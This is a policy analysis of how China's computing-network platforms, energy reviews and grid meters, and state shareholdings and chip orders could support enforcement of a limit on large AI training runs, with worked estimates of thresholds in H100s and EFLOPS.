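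Computing work is already scheduled, but through separate systems. At a data center in Jianyang, near Chengdu, Xinhua reporters saw a technology company's urgent request to train a model arrive on a regional platform, and staff found machines for it. The center's owner had listed about 10 EFLOPS of free capacity on the platform. In Zhengzhou, tens of thousands of domestic chips serve a national supercomputing network that also connects to the wider scheduling system. An executive of the company that runs the site said coordination had raised utilization from under 50% to full load, though this is a vendor's claim about its own product.

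China has no national dispatcher who can order a computing center to take or drop a job. Zhang Huawei, who manages China Mobile's scheduling platform, told People's Daily that the industry still had to work out whether it needed a unified scheduling authority and how the parties would share the proceeds. He favored market matching. Electricity dispatchers can order power stations to cut their output, and similar authority over computing would help enforce an AI limit.

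MIIT runs its own platform, which it calls the computing internet. In November 2026 it opened a regional interconnection node in Hubei to connect the province's industries with computing resources in the east and west. The 2023 action plan had promised a common system of identifiers for computing resources, and the ministry had assigned 11.98 million of them by the end of September 2026, as 聯合新聞網 reported. The identifiers probably label servers, services or slices of capacity, or include machines outside the platform's pool of 362 EFLOPS. If each identifier stood for one chip in that pool, the average chip would perform about 30 trillion operations a second, roughly 3% of an H100's rate. The system therefore probably doesn't provide a serial number for every AI chip, which a foreign inspector would find extremely useful.

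The NDRC and MIIT are thus building two partial records of the same industry. Officials say the aim is a single national ledger, but neither body has one yet.

Standards would let the systems work together. In January 2026 the national committee for data standards began twelve projects on the network, including one on the interface centers use to send monitoring data and others on metering, billing, scheduling and security. More than 60 experts and industry representatives reviewed two of the drafts in April. SESEC expects European firms to have to comply with the standards to sell in China. However, the Z in the project numbers marks them as guidance documents, which rank below mandatory standards, so a domestic owner could probably ignore them unless a ministry or customer insisted.

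The metering project matters for an AI limit because official figures for AI compute can be hard to interpret. In 2023 MIIT aimed for more than 300 EFLOPS of total computing by 2025, with AI compute making up 35%, or about 105 EFLOPS. The official figure for AI compute at the end of 2025 was 1,590 EFLOPS. Companies may have built fifteen times what the ministry planned, or the ministry may have set the target at 32-bit precision and counted the result at 16-bit. In the second case, going by the H100's speeds at each precision, the industry met the target almost exactly. A metering standard that fixed the precision could remove this ambiguity.

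### Plans for the rest of the decade

In October 2026 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued guidelines listing 19 measures on technology and growth, according to Global Times' *China rolls out 19 measures for new quality productive forces*. Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026) reports that the guidelines include the computing network alongside a national blockchain network. They are not the network's founding rules, but they raise its political rank. That may help when a province and a ministry disagree, since both answer to the Central Committee and the State Council. Two weeks later the Party's cyberspace commission issued a national plan for digital development that again urged faster construction, according to Yicai, a Chinese business news service.

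In November, MIIT, the NDRC and the CAC, the internet regulator, issued a joint roadmap to 2030. They want clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips and faster links between the hubs and the places with the most demand. The joint roadmap is some reason to expect that the ministries will merge their records, though it does not oblige them to. They also want to expand Chinese data centers abroad, which the domestic platforms might not cover.

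*China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June on a draft five-year plan for a national network of AI data centers that would run on 80% domestic technology. The funding may be larger than any so far. If the state paid for the centers, it could make reporting a condition of the funds.

### What centers report and what a limit would need

People's Daily describes what the monitoring platform displays, but its report does not show that every operator is legally required to supply the data. The table lists the data officials appear to collect through the network and how it would be used to enforce an AI limit.

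| Information | What the network collects | Use under an AI limit |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Yes, for connected centers | Identifies sites that could carry out a large training run |
| Location | Yes, at least by region | Tells inspectors where to go |
| Load | Yes, as workload and utilization | Shows how much computing a site could have done in a given period |
| Individual chips | Apparently not | Shows whether chips have gone missing or moved |
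| Customer | Schedulers would know it for jobs they place | Shows who is responsible for a run |
| Nature of the job | Schedulers know some details, such as the chip type needed | Separates a forbidden run from a permitted one |

Capacity and load figures alone would be enough to rule out most sites if negotiators chose a high ceiling. A site cannot perform more operations than its speed multiplied by the time it spends working. To perform 10^27 operations in 90 days, a site would need to run at about 129 EFLOPS throughout, which is the rated speed of 129,000 H100s. Officials could ignore any smaller site, and any larger one whose machines had been idle too often to reach that total, leaving only a handful of campuses to examine more closely.

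With a ceiling of 10^24, the same calculation gives 129 H100s. Thousands of universities, hospitals and companies might own that many, and most would be using them for permitted work. Overseers could not confirm this from load data, so they would need to know what each job was. None of the twelve standards projects mentions the content of jobs in its title. This is unsurprising, because the planners designed the network to fill idle machines, and for that it doesn't matter whether a customer is training a chatbot or rendering a film.

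Officials could fairly easily add a question about computing jobs to an existing interface. They would still have to rely on the operator's answer unless they could check it against information the operator does not control.

### Training across distant sites

These calculations assume that a training run stays at one site. Chinese engineers are working to remove that restriction. In October 2026 Liu Yunjie, chief scientist at Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing, proposed a "high-speed rail for computing power" in *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal. He reported that tests in China had trained large models across sites 2,000 kilometers apart at 98% of the efficiency of a single site, according to a translation by the newsletter Ginger River. He argued that China cannot yet match the best foreign chips, so it should use better networks to combine its scattered chips into "one immense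 supercomputer".

Splitting a training run between sites is difficult because the machines must repeatedly exchange updates to the model. Suppose two sites train a model with 100 billion parameters, each stored in two bytes. A full exchange carries 200 gigabytes, which takes four seconds on a 400-gigabit-per-second line. If each training step takes ten seconds of computing and the sites exchange updates after every step, they spend about 71% of their time computing. If they exchange updates only after every twenty steps, that share rises to 98%. Distance adds little delay, since a signal crosses 2,000 kilometers of fiber in about a hundredth of a second.

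A figure of 98% is therefore plausible, but its meaning depends on the size of the model, the number of chips, the capacity of the line and how often the sites exchanged results. If sites exchange results rarely, their copies of the model diverge and the model may learn less from the same amount of work, so keeping the chips busy does not prove that the model is as good as one trained at a single site. Lost data also reduces efficiency. Liu writes that on traditional networks, losing more than 0.5% of packets halves transmission efficiency, and losing more than 1% reduces it almost to zero. He is promoting the kind of network that his laboratory studies, so independent tests would be stronger evidence than his summary.

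If the claim holds for large runs, a limit that counts each site separately would be easy to get around. Thirteen centers with 10,000 H100s each could together pass 10^27 operations in about three months, although none would look suspicious alone. Overseers would have to add up the computing done at sites that work together, so they would need to know which sites exchange large amounts of data for weeks. Beijing could probably find out, because the three state-owned telecom operators run many of the lines between centers, but foreign inspectors at a single site would see only an ordinary center with a busy connection.

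Pooling also gives owners a reason to disclose their computing capacity. A company with idle machines in a small city can sell time on them only if it lists them on a platform, describes them in a standard format and lets someone meter their use. Hubei's branch of China Mobile is already bringing idle capacity from local owners under one management system. The market would put some of the small sites that satellites are likely to miss on an official list, without anyone having to search for them. Owners with something to hide would not list their machines. Neither would a secret state program, which could use the same cables to spread its work over many buildings.

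### The tasks these rules would serve

The network would be most useful for finding existing chips. By March 2026 officials could see the capacity and load of nearly three-quarters of the country's AI compute. Much of the rest is probably in places that are harder to connect. Schaefer notes that state-owned companies and government agencies have long preferred on-site machines to cloud services, which has left many small, fragmented data centers. The Five-Year Plan encourages a move to public clouds, and if it succeeds, officials will have fewer owners to deal with. Until then, enforcing a limit that covered clusters as small as 16 H100s would still require a separate search for those outside the network.

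The siting rules could help keep new chips under oversight, because they concentrate large centers in a few regions and may give Beijing a say before construction. But they provide no way to track individual chips from the factory or customs office to a rack. Authorities could know about every large campus in Inner Mongolia and still miss a shipment of chips to an older building in Shenzhen.

The rules help least with stopping forbidden use. Schedulers can reject a job submitted through their platform, but a developer that trains on its own cluster does not need their approval. Officials might come to suspect such a run from load data after several weeks. To end it, they would have to order the company to stop or cut off its electricity, under powers that the siting and network rules do not provide.

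## Energy permits and grid connection

A developer who wants to open a computing center in China needs officials' permission to use the energy and, in nearly every case, a state-owned grid company to deliver it. If Beijing agreed to an AI limit, officials could withhold energy from a new site or cut off an existing one. They could also check what the owner tells them against electricity meter records.

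### The energy-saving review

The energy-saving review covers how much energy a project will use, how efficient it is, and how it will affect local targets. The NDRC issued the current national rules, known as Order 31, in July 2025, according to LexisNexis' *NDRC Issues Measures for Energy Conservation Review and Carbon Emission Evaluation* (2025). Provinces then write their own detailed versions. Inner Mongolia, which has some of the largest data-center clusters, has implementing rules that took effect with the national ones on 1 September 2025.

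The developer submits a report on the project's expected energy use, fuel mix and carbon emissions, and compares them with national and industry standards. Outside experts have seven working days to assess the report. Officials then have twelve more to decide, or twenty-two in complicated cases. This leaves little time to check the plans for a large campus, so reviewers probably rely heavily on the developer's figures.

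Refits and expansions also need a review, and an owner must apply again after changing the main energy-using equipment. Shaanxi's provincial rules count a project that only buys equipment as started once the machines arrive and installation begins. An owner who refilled an approved data hall with AI chips would therefore probably need new approval if the hall used enough energy.

Officials convert all of a project's energy use into tonnes of coal equivalent, and the total determines which level of government decides on its permit. Under the national standard, a kilowatt-hour of electricity counts as 0.1229 kg of standard coal, which contains the same amount of heat. For the very largest projects, officials also calculate the total using the roughly 0.3 kg of coal that a power station burns to generate a kilowatt-hour, and they use the higher result. The table converts Inner Mongolia's thresholds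 into a constant electrical load and a number of H100s, using Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of about one kilowatt per chip.

| Yearly energy use (tonnes of coal equivalent) | Constant load | Rough number of H100s | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | Under 0.9 MW | Under 900 | Nobody separately; the owner fills in a declaration |
| 1,000 to 5,000 | 0.9 to 4.6 MW | 900 to 4,600 | County |
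| 5,000 to 10,000 | 4.6 to 9.3 MW | 4,600 to 9,300 | City |
| 10,000 or more | 9.3 MW or more | 9,300 or more | Region (equivalent to a province) |
| 500,000 or more, in a "key sector" | About 190 MW or more, at 0.3 kg | 190,000 or more | NDRC |

A center that draws 100 MW all year uses 876 GWh. At 0.1229 kg of standard coal per kilowatt-hour, that is about 108,000 tonnes, nearly eleven times the threshold for review by the region. At 0.3 kg, it is about 263,000 tonnes, just over half the threshold for NDRC review. If the 100 MW covered only the computing equipment, cooling and other losses might add a fifth to these totals, which would still leave the decision with the region.

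At full load, a 1 GW site like those DeepSeek and Z.AI are building would use about 1.08 million tonnes at the lower factor and 2.6 million at the higher one. Even at half load, it would use more than 500,000 tonnes by either factor. NDRC officials should therefore review both companies' sites if computing counts as a key sector, which the NDRC itself decides.

BloombergNEF reports that large projects now need central approval before construction, which fits this rule well. If BloombergNEF meant this rule, the requirement applies from about 190 MW, and officials approve a project's energy use and emissions, not its use for AI. Officials in Beijing would also depend on local governments for much of their information. The city prepares the first opinion, which covers market demand and existing capacity, and the region checks the file before sending it on. A city that wants the investment has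 reason to present the project favorably.

An owner might also try to stay below 500,000 tonnes by dividing a campus into several projects. Inner Mongolia forbids this and cancels any approval obtained that way. But developers may build in phases, so officials would have to judge whether five 180 MW phases were really one project.

The threshold for NDRC review is high relative to proposed AI limits. Running at full rated speed, 129,000 H100s could reach 10^27 operations in 90 days and would draw about 129 MW, so the region would review the site instead of the NDRC. If the chips averaged a more realistic third of that speed, the developer would need three times as many, drawing nearly 390 MW, and the project would go to the NDRC. A cluster that could exceed the strictest proposed limit, 10^24 operations, in 90 days would use too little energy to need any review.

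The central government took over energy reviews of the largest projects only recently. Under the rules in force from 2017, local officials conducted every review, and provinces handled projects using 5,000 tonnes of coal equivalent or more a year. The provincial threshold has since doubled, and a draft from Zhejiang, a province on the east coast, would let cities review projects of up to 50,000 tonnes, or about 46 MW, enough for some 46,000 H100s. Cities that compete for investment may therefore decide on more of the middle-sized campuses.

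The energy conservation review has been better at blocking projects before approval than at monitoring them afterward. China Policy's *carbon emissions to be included in energy conservation review system* (2025) reports that an NDRC official acknowledged weaknesses in supervision during and after construction. Order 31 strengthens those checks, but it is too recent for there to be much evidence on whether they work.

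### From energy quotas to carbon targets

A province with little energy to spare may not want a new computing center, even one that meets the technical standards. Under a system called dual control, Beijing set targets for each province's total energy use and its energy use per unit of output. A new computing center used up part of that allowance, so provincial leaders had to weigh it against a steel mill or a chemical plant. Energy quotas still matter in the east. Inc. Russia reported that BloombergNEF analysts expect them, along with high electricity prices, to restrict data-center growth in the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai.

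In July 2024 the NDRC and other bodies published a special action plan for green data centers. It encouraged local governments to offset each new center's energy use with an equal or larger cut at inefficient older ones. Applied strictly, this would cap the electricity that a province's data centers use, but the plan does not require it.

Beijing is replacing the energy targets with carbon targets. From 2026 it grades provincial leaders mainly on total carbon emissions, carbon emissions per unit of output, coal and oil consumption, and the share of energy from non-fossil sources. Energy saving remains only as a supporting indicator. The Party's Organization Department, which manages officials' careers, guides the grading, so provincial leaders have a personal reason to care about the results. The NDRC carries out the grading with other ministries.

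These targets give provincial leaders less reason to limit electricity use. The national measure of energy use per unit of output already excludes non-fossil energy, according to GMT8 Press' *By 2025, the national carbon dioxide emissions per 10,000 yuan of GDP* (2026). If officials treated provincial totals the same way, a 100 MW center that got 80% of its power from wind and sun would add about 22,000 tonnes to its province's total instead of 108,000. Five such centers would add about as much as one running entirely on coal. Energy quotas were not meant to limit AI, but they did limit how much computing a province could easily take on, and this effect will weaken as the power supply becomes cleaner.

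### Efficiency ceilings and green power

Officials also cap power usage effectiveness (PUE), a center's total electricity use divided by that of its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.5, cooling and other overhead use half as much electricity as the computers. The 2024 action plan set the cap at 1.25 for new large centers by the end of 2025, and at 1.2 for projects in the national hubs. Uptime Institute's *China* (2025) gives 1.3 and 1.25, but the plan itself explicitly states the lower figures.

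A PUE ceiling limits wasted power but does not cap computing. With a 100 MW supply, a center with a PUE of 1.5 has about 67 MW for its computers, while one with a PUE of 1.2 has about 83 MW, a quarter more. The 2024 plan also requires new centers to use efficient servers, but Uptime Institute notes that the mandatory server standard covers general-purpose machines and excludes high-performance systems, so it may not apply to many AI servers.

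The city of Beijing requires existing data centers that use at least 5 million kWh a year, a constant load of only about 0.6 MW, to keep their PUE at or below 1.35. Under the city's plan for existing data centers, officials monitor energy use online and keep a register of sites, which would help them find older centers when enforcing an AI limit. The plan also offers support to owners who convert ordinary data centers into AI computing centers.

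For new projects in the hubs, the 2024 plan set a target of more than 80% green power by the end of 2025. In March 2025 officials said that the share should rise further, 环球网 reported. Officials must examine each developer's renewable-energy plan as an important part of the review, so a developer who cannot show a credible plan may fail.

An operator can meet the requirement by buying electricity directly from a wind or solar farm, or by buying green certificates, which Uptime Institute describes as the only official proof of renewable use. Each certificate represents 1,000 kWh generated by a renewable plant. The plant may be far away, so a center can hold enough certificates while most of its electricity comes from coal. Certificates would still help an overseer detect under-reported electricity use, because a 100 MW center would need about 700,000 of them a year and an owner who under-reported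 would have to explain why it was buying so many.

The share of green power varies. In Zhongwei, a large data-center base in Ningxia, it was just over 65% in 2025, according to 环球网. Some of the data centers there probably predate the rule on new projects, so the figure does not show that anyone broke it.

### Connecting to the grid

State-owned companies run China's electricity grid. BloombergNEF found that developers in some regions build data centers faster than grid companies extend their lines. The wait for a connection gives officials more time to stop a project. Inner Mongolia's rules let officials order the owner of an unapproved project to stop building or operating, but do not require the grid company to refuse a connection. Officials would need a separate order or the grid company's informal cooperation to deny electricity to a project that failed review.

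National policy on connection mostly aims to supply computing centers faster. In April 2026 NDRC issued its *Action Plan for Promoting Two-Way Empowerment Between Artificial Intelligence and Energy* (2026) with the National Energy Administration, MIIT and the National Data Administration, and the National Energy Administration released it in May. The plan lists 29 tasks, Xinhua reported, and the four bodies want AI computing facilities to have a much more secure supply of clean energy by 2030. They also want to plan new computing hubs and large renewable bases together, and to explore supplying centers directly from nuclear power and hydrogen, according to GMT8 Press' *Four departments* (2026).

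A wind or solar farm can supply a data center through a direct line instead of the public grid, an arrangement planners call green direct connection. On 2 May 2026, a 500 MW solar plant began supplying data centers in Zhongwei this way. If it produced the equivalent of 1,500 hours a year at full power, it would generate 750 GWh, about 86% of what a 100 MW center uses in a year. A direct line reduces a center's dependence on the grid company, but a solar plant produces nothing at night, so for now the center would still need the grid or very large batteries.

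### What the meters record

MIIT runs its own energy inspections, and its 2024 handbook for data centers details what officials ask for. The inspections cover large centers and others on the list of key energy users, with a suggested minimum consumption of 10 million kWh a year. That is an average draw of about 1.1 MW, or roughly 1,100 H100s.

Owners must report monthly electricity use, separately for the whole site and the computing equipment. They must list their meters and say whether each is within its calibration period. They must also name the substation supplying each incoming line and provide a diagram of the power system. Inspectors then visit, check the figures against original records and receipts, and copy documents as evidence. A company manager signs the findings.

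Owners must also state on the form which types of server the center uses, such as ordinary processors or GPUs (the kind of chip most used for AI), and the share of each. Another question covers the center's purpose, and the suggested answers include AI training and AI inference (running a finished model to answer users' queries). This information is closer to what an AI limit would require than the load data that the national computing network collects. An inspector with a GPU inventory could judge whether a center was capable of a large training run. However, inspectors check energy use rather than what the machines compute, so the only evidence of a center's purpose is the owner's statement.

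More centers are coming under these inspections. MIIT's 2026 plan lists computing facilities beside steel and cement, according to Dialogue Earth's *China calls for supervision of energy use and emissions in AI infrastructure* (2026). Shanghai is inspecting sites with more than 800 standard racks, or about 2 MW at MIIT's 2.5 kW per rack (*上海市经济信息化委关于组织开展2026年度工业节能监察工作的通知*, 2026). *上海市2026年度重点行业领域节能监察单位名单* (2026) lists some of the centers the city will inspect, including a Tencent AI computing center.

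Published inspection results are less informative. In December 2025 the Beijing Municipal Development and Reform Commission checked two data-center projects and a telecom hub for compliance with the energy-saving review and found no violations, according to its *北京市发展和改革委员会2025年第四季度固定资产投资项目节能审查双随机执法检查结果*. It did the checks online, so it probably would not have noticed an unreported hall full of chips.

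Even the national total is uncertain. People's Daily, citing the National Energy Administration, reported that Chinese computing centers used 170 TWh of electricity in 2025. BloombergNEF forecasts a 151% rise to 329 TWh in 2030, which implies a starting point of about 131 TWh. The two organizations probably count different kinds of facility. The 39 TWh gap is about what 45 centers of 100 MW would use in a year, so an overseer could not find hidden capacity by comparing totals without agreement on what to count.

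Electricity use is also a poor guide to whether a chip is training a model or serving users, because the chip can draw similar power in both cases. The pattern over a day might help distinguish them, since public demand for a chatbot usually falls at night while a training run continues. But the handbook calls only for monthly totals, which hide that pattern.

Monthly electricity totals are more useful for enforcing a high compute ceiling than a low one. If H100s ran at a third of their rated speed, a run of 10^24 operations would use about 0.8 GWh. A 100 MW center uses 72 GWh in a 30-day month, so the run would add at most about 1% to the monthly total, and nothing if it replaced other work. A run of 10^27 operations would use about 830 GWh, nearly everything the center consumes in a year. Under the higher ceiling, electricity records could rule out most sites, as load data could. Chinese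 chips may need more energy for the same work, so an overseer would have to adjust the figures for the chips at each site.

These records are more useful to Beijing than to foreign governments. The grid company's readings are independent of a private owner, so central officials can use them to catch a firm that lies. But the state owns the grid company, so a foreign government that suspected Beijing itself would have to ask whether the readings were genuine.

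### Cutting a center off

Officials could physically cut the power to a computing center, as local governments did to factories in 2021. It is less clear whether the energy rules would give them grounds to do so. In Inner Mongolia, officials may act against an owner who skipped the energy review, made a major change without permission, or exceeded the approved energy use by more than 10%. They first order the owner to correct the problem. If the owner fails to, and the project never passed review, the energy office can ask the government at its own level, which may be the one that attracted the investment, to order the site closed.

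An owner who trained a forbidden model within the approved energy allowance would break none of these rules. The 10% tolerance is also generous, since at a 100 MW center it amounts to 10 MW, enough to power about 10,000 H100s. To enforce an AI limit under the energy rules, Beijing would have to add the limit to the grounds for closure. Party leaders could also order the grid company to act, and a state-owned company would be unlikely to refuse.

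Cutting power to a data center would also stop work for its other customers, so officials would probably hesitate to do it on suspicion alone. The threat of a cut would therefore be more useful for making an owner let inspectors in than for halting one particular run.

A center can also keep running for a while on its own generators. MIIT's handbook requires owners to report backup power and list the meters on generator circuits. Diesel generators burn about a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour, so a 100 MW center would need some 600,000 liters a day, or about 20 tanker trucks, which officials would almost certainly notice. A 1 MW cluster would need one truck every five days and could continue for weeks. Private wind or solar farms with batteries would keep a center running longer after a power cut, but they need permits, so officials would know about them.

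Small clusters are the largest gap in oversight of private owners. Below 1,000 tonnes, the owner only has to describe the project's energy use on a form and declare that the information is true. The form does not ask for the type of chip or its intended use, so an owner planning to evade a limit could leave out the purpose.

Projects that involve state secrets need neither the review nor the declaration, so the gap in the records for state programs could be any size. Senior officials would know about a secret military computing center, so the exemption would not weaken Beijing's control over it. But the center would be missing from the ordinary energy records, and the government could show foreign inspectors a complete set of those records without revealing it.

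### Surplus wind and solar power

Beijing also wants computing centers to use more electricity. The five-year energy plan published in June 2026 treats computing as a source of demand to connect to clean power, according to *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (Ma, 2026). Ma, who directs the research center Carnegie China, notes that the largest data-center clusters are in regions where wind and solar farms most often have to throw power away. He thinks Beijing would rather sell clean energy to data centers at home than keep increasing its solar panel exports, which have angered other governments.

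Electricity use at the computing centers in the eight hubs grew by about 39.5% a year over the three years to 2025, and by 66.5% a year in Inner Mongolia, People's Daily reported. Chongqing has little desert wind and solar power of its own. Under its June 2026 plan, the city will use computing centers in Xinjiang and aims to have 100 EFLOPS of AI compute available for scheduling by 2027. Under the 2024 action plan, local officials are to speed up the energy review for AI centers in the national layout and guarantee their energy supply. These centers are probably among the sites that an AI limit would concern most.

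A site that used 1 GW all year and got 80% of its power from renewables would buy about 7 TWh of wind and solar power annually. Producing that much from solar alone would take roughly 4.7 GW of panels, each generating the equivalent of 1,500 hours at full output a year. If officials closed the site, its suppliers would lose those sales in a region that already has too much power, and provincial leaders would find it harder to show progress on clean energy.

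This interest would work against some AI limits more strongly than others. A ban on training larger models would not reduce the wind farms' electricity sales, because developers could use the same chips to serve customers. A cap on the number of chips or on new data centers would reduce sales, so energy officials, state-owned power companies and western provinces would have reason to oppose it.

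## State shareholdings, state-owned operators and orders about chips

Energy officials can refuse a computing center or shut it down, but the energy rules don't let them control what a company trains there. Beijing can also influence companies directly. It owns some of the firms that run computing centers, holds small stakes with special rights in others, finances chipmakers, and gives orders to firms in which it owns no shares. There is much stronger evidence that it has used orders to control AI chips than that it has used shareholdings to do so.

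### State-owned operators

SASAC, a government commission, oversees the state's interest in the three telecom operators and other state-owned companies. *China's AI Policies*, a draft comparison with the United States by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, describes it as steering these companies as a shareholder would, not as a regulator. The Party also picks the operators' top executives, so they would risk their careers by ignoring Beijing. Under an AI limit, Beijing could tell the operators to refuse certain training jobs, hand over customer records or disconnect a site, and it probably wouldn't need a new law to do so.

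Beijing already has stricter rules for state firms than for private ones. According to a Bloomberg report relayed by SoylentNews, China was preparing in January 2026 to let private companies import Nvidia's H200, a chip with about the same rated speed as the H100. The government planned to bar state-owned enterprises, the military, sensitive agencies and critical infrastructure from buying the chip.

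But private companies hold much of the compute that an AI limit would cover. Alibaba is prominent in AI cloud services, and ByteDance, Huawei, Tencent and Baidu all had meaningful shares of revenue in the first half of 2025, Jernite and colleagues report. In late January Beijing cleared ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 H200s, according to MPost's *China Clears Major Tech Firms To Buy Over 400K Nvidia H200 Chips* (2026). Those chips would have added about 400 EFLOPS, a quarter of the official national total at the end of 2025. Chinese firms had ordered more than two million H200s, which would have more than doubled that total.

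State control of the operators would therefore not be enough to enforce a limit. It might not be enough even inside the operators' own buildings, because a customer that rents a hall and installs its own servers does not have to tell the operator what it runs on them.

### Golden shares

A golden share is a small state holding, often 1%, that carries special rights. Margaret Thatcher's government used golden shares in the 1980s to keep a veto over companies it had privatized, according to von Carnap's *Private Enterprise under Xiconomics* (2025). In China they began as a way to control the media. Xi endorsed them in 2013, and in 2016 the media regulator advised state groups to ask for at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content. In 2017 the CAC, the internet regulator, told online news services to adopt the system, according to *China's Use of Golden Shares* (2024), a report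 by Sayari, a company that sells corporate data.

ByteDance is the best-documented case because the Financial Times saw company documents and described them in a January 2023 article that the NZ Herald republished. In April 2021, three state groups, one connected to the CAC, paid 2 million yuan for 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese unit. That price valued the unit at 200 million yuan (about $30 million), a tiny fraction of ByteDance's value, so the state was evidently paying for the rights that came with the stake.

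The state groups could name one of the unit's three directors, and they chose Wu Shugang, a Party official who had run the CAC division that supervises online commentary. Wu votes on business strategy, investment plans, mergers, the use of profits, and the choice and pay of the top three executives, though the other two directors can outvote him on some issues. He has more power over content. The company cannot appoint or dismiss its editor-in-chief without his approval, and he can chair its content safety committee or choose who does. The board must meet at least once a quarter, and whenever he asks.

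| Parent company | Unit | State holder of the 1% | What it is known to have gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Beijing ByteDance Technology, later renamed Douyin Information Service | CAC-connected company, April 2021 | One of three directors, approval of the editor-in-chief, a vote on investment plans |
| Weibo | Beijing Weimeng | CAC-connected company, by 2021 | Rights unclear |
| Kuaishou | Beijing Kuaishou Technology | Beijing's city broadcaster, 2022 | A director; Kuaishou denies that there is a veto |
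| Alibaba | Guangzhou Lujiao, linked to a browser and video service | CAC-connected company, January 2023 | A director |
| Alibaba | Youku Film and Television | Zhejiang's state media group | A director |
| Tencent | Shenzhen Yayue Technology | CAC-connected company, October 2023 | Rights unclear |

Asia Fund Managers' *China takes golden shares in Alibaba, Tencent next* reports the second Alibaba stake. Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown* quotes the law professor Angela Zhang as saying that the stakes in ByteDance and Weibo's parent Sina let the government veto important corporate decisions. ByteDance's bylaws clearly support her claim for the choice of editor, but less clearly for investment.

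The stakes are also poorly placed for controlling compute. According to Weibo's 2021 Hong Kong listing document, the state's 1% stake is in the unit that holds Weibo's operating licenses, while a different unit holds its investments. ByteDance likewise said that its part-state unit held the licenses for two apps and could not see into ByteDance's global operations. A company could therefore own its AI chips through a subsidiary in which the state has no share.

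Tencent bargained for an official body from its home city, Shenzhen, to take the stake instead of the CAC-connected fund from Beijing. Sayari found that a company linked to the fund's probable CAC officials bought the stake anyway. Beijing apparently insisted when it cared who sat on the board, which supports the view that large firms have little room to negotiate with the central government.

Outsiders may be undercounting golden shares because Chinese corporate records do not label them. Sayari looks for clues such as a 1% holding, a state parent, and a suddenly appointed director with the same name as an official. Von Carnap thinks the number is still limited and that the shareholdings mostly concern data and content.

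### State money in AI developers

State investors supplied more than 90% of the committed capital that the data provider Zerone tracked in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021, according to *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026). The money reaches companies through national funds, local investment vehicles, state-owned enterprises and privately managed funds. A city's fund answers first to the city, so the 90% share isn't a measure of Beijing's own control. State investment also hasn't reliably brought influence over companies. *Beijing tightens grip with 1% stake and seat on board* (BusinessLive, 2021) reports that state bodies had put billions into start-ups before 2021, but few if any had gained a board seat.

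The state has obtained only a small stake in DeepSeek, a leading AI developer that does not need its money. In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that the state's main semiconductor fund was seeking to lead the company's first outside funding round. When the round closed in June, a different state vehicle, the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, had contributed about $150 million of the more than $7.4 billion raised, or about 2%, according to Outlook Business' *China's AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round*. At a valuation of $50 billion, the fund's investment bought about 0.3% of the company.

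The state fund got better terms than the other outside investors, though. Tencent and the others had to invest through a partnership run by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, with no votes and a five-year lock-up. The state fund invested directly, kept its votes and can sell at any time, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*, which notes that Reuters could not verify the details. CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote*, a newsletter article, puts Liang's control at roughly 84%, so the fund cannot outvote him.

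A second round in the autumn brought in more state money. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reported on 20 November that company registry records list China Mobile, China Telecom and an entity under Citic Securities among the investors. The investors' joint platform holds 17.3% of DeepSeek. China Mobile put up about 7.7% of the round, so its indirect share is roughly 1.3%. If the round raised 105.5 billion yuan, as earlier reports said, China Mobile paid about 8 billion, eight times what the state AI fund invested in June. The records do not show who can vote.

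China Mobile thus runs computing centers, owns part of a leading customer for compute, and helps back the CAC-connected fund that took the stake in Alibaba's unit. In principle, Beijing could learn about DeepSeek's plans through any of these connections. But the people who hold these positions work in different parts of a large company, and a manager responsible for the investment would want DeepSeek to train better models.

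After visiting the World AI Conference in July, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that central and local governments were seeking equity in start-ups, but that firms planning to expand abroad often resisted because a state shareholder can be a liability there. DeepSeek, which they call "partially state-owned", had less reason to worry, since many governments already treat it with suspicion.

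### State funds in chipmakers

The semiconductor fund, usually called the Big Fund, raised $47 billion in 2024 from the finance ministry, local governments and state banks, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *DeepSeek poderá valer 38 mil milhões de euros*. It has financed SMIC, China's largest and most advanced contract chipmaker, and the memory-chip maker YMTC. State investors have also backed CXMT, another memory maker. As an owner, the state could ask how many AI chips a plant had shipped and to whom, which would help it oversee new chips.

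Factory records would not account for all new compute, however. A February 2026 memo by Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, cites an estimate that American rules would let Chinese buyers acquire just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that domestic factories would make that year. Domestic output would therefore be below 500,000 chips, or at most about 500 EFLOPS if each matched an H200. That is less than 400 EFLOPS over nine months, but the official total rose by about 1,000 EFLOPS between the end of 2025 and September 2026. The rest could have come from weaker chips, imports, stockpiles, or centers that officials had not counted before. Some may also have come from smuggled chips, though the gap alone doesn't prove that.

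The state's investments also give it a reason not to want a limit. The Big Fund exists to make China self-sufficient in chips, and a cap on AI compute would shrink the market for what the companies it invests in produce. A cap on only the largest training runs would hurt these companies less, as it would the wind farms that supply computing centers.

### Orders about foreign chips

In September 2025 the CAC ordered large internet companies to stop buying Nvidia processors, according to *Signaling Confidence in Its Domestic Industry, China Bans Foreign AI Chips* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington. Customs officers cracked down on Nvidia imports at the ports in early October.

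A wider order was reported on 5 November. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that new data centers that had received any state funds could use only domestic AI chips (Free Malaysia Today, *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*, 2025). Projects less than 30% complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. FDD calls the order legislation, but Reuters' sources described it as guidance, and Tom's Hardware's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers* notes that the government had not published it.

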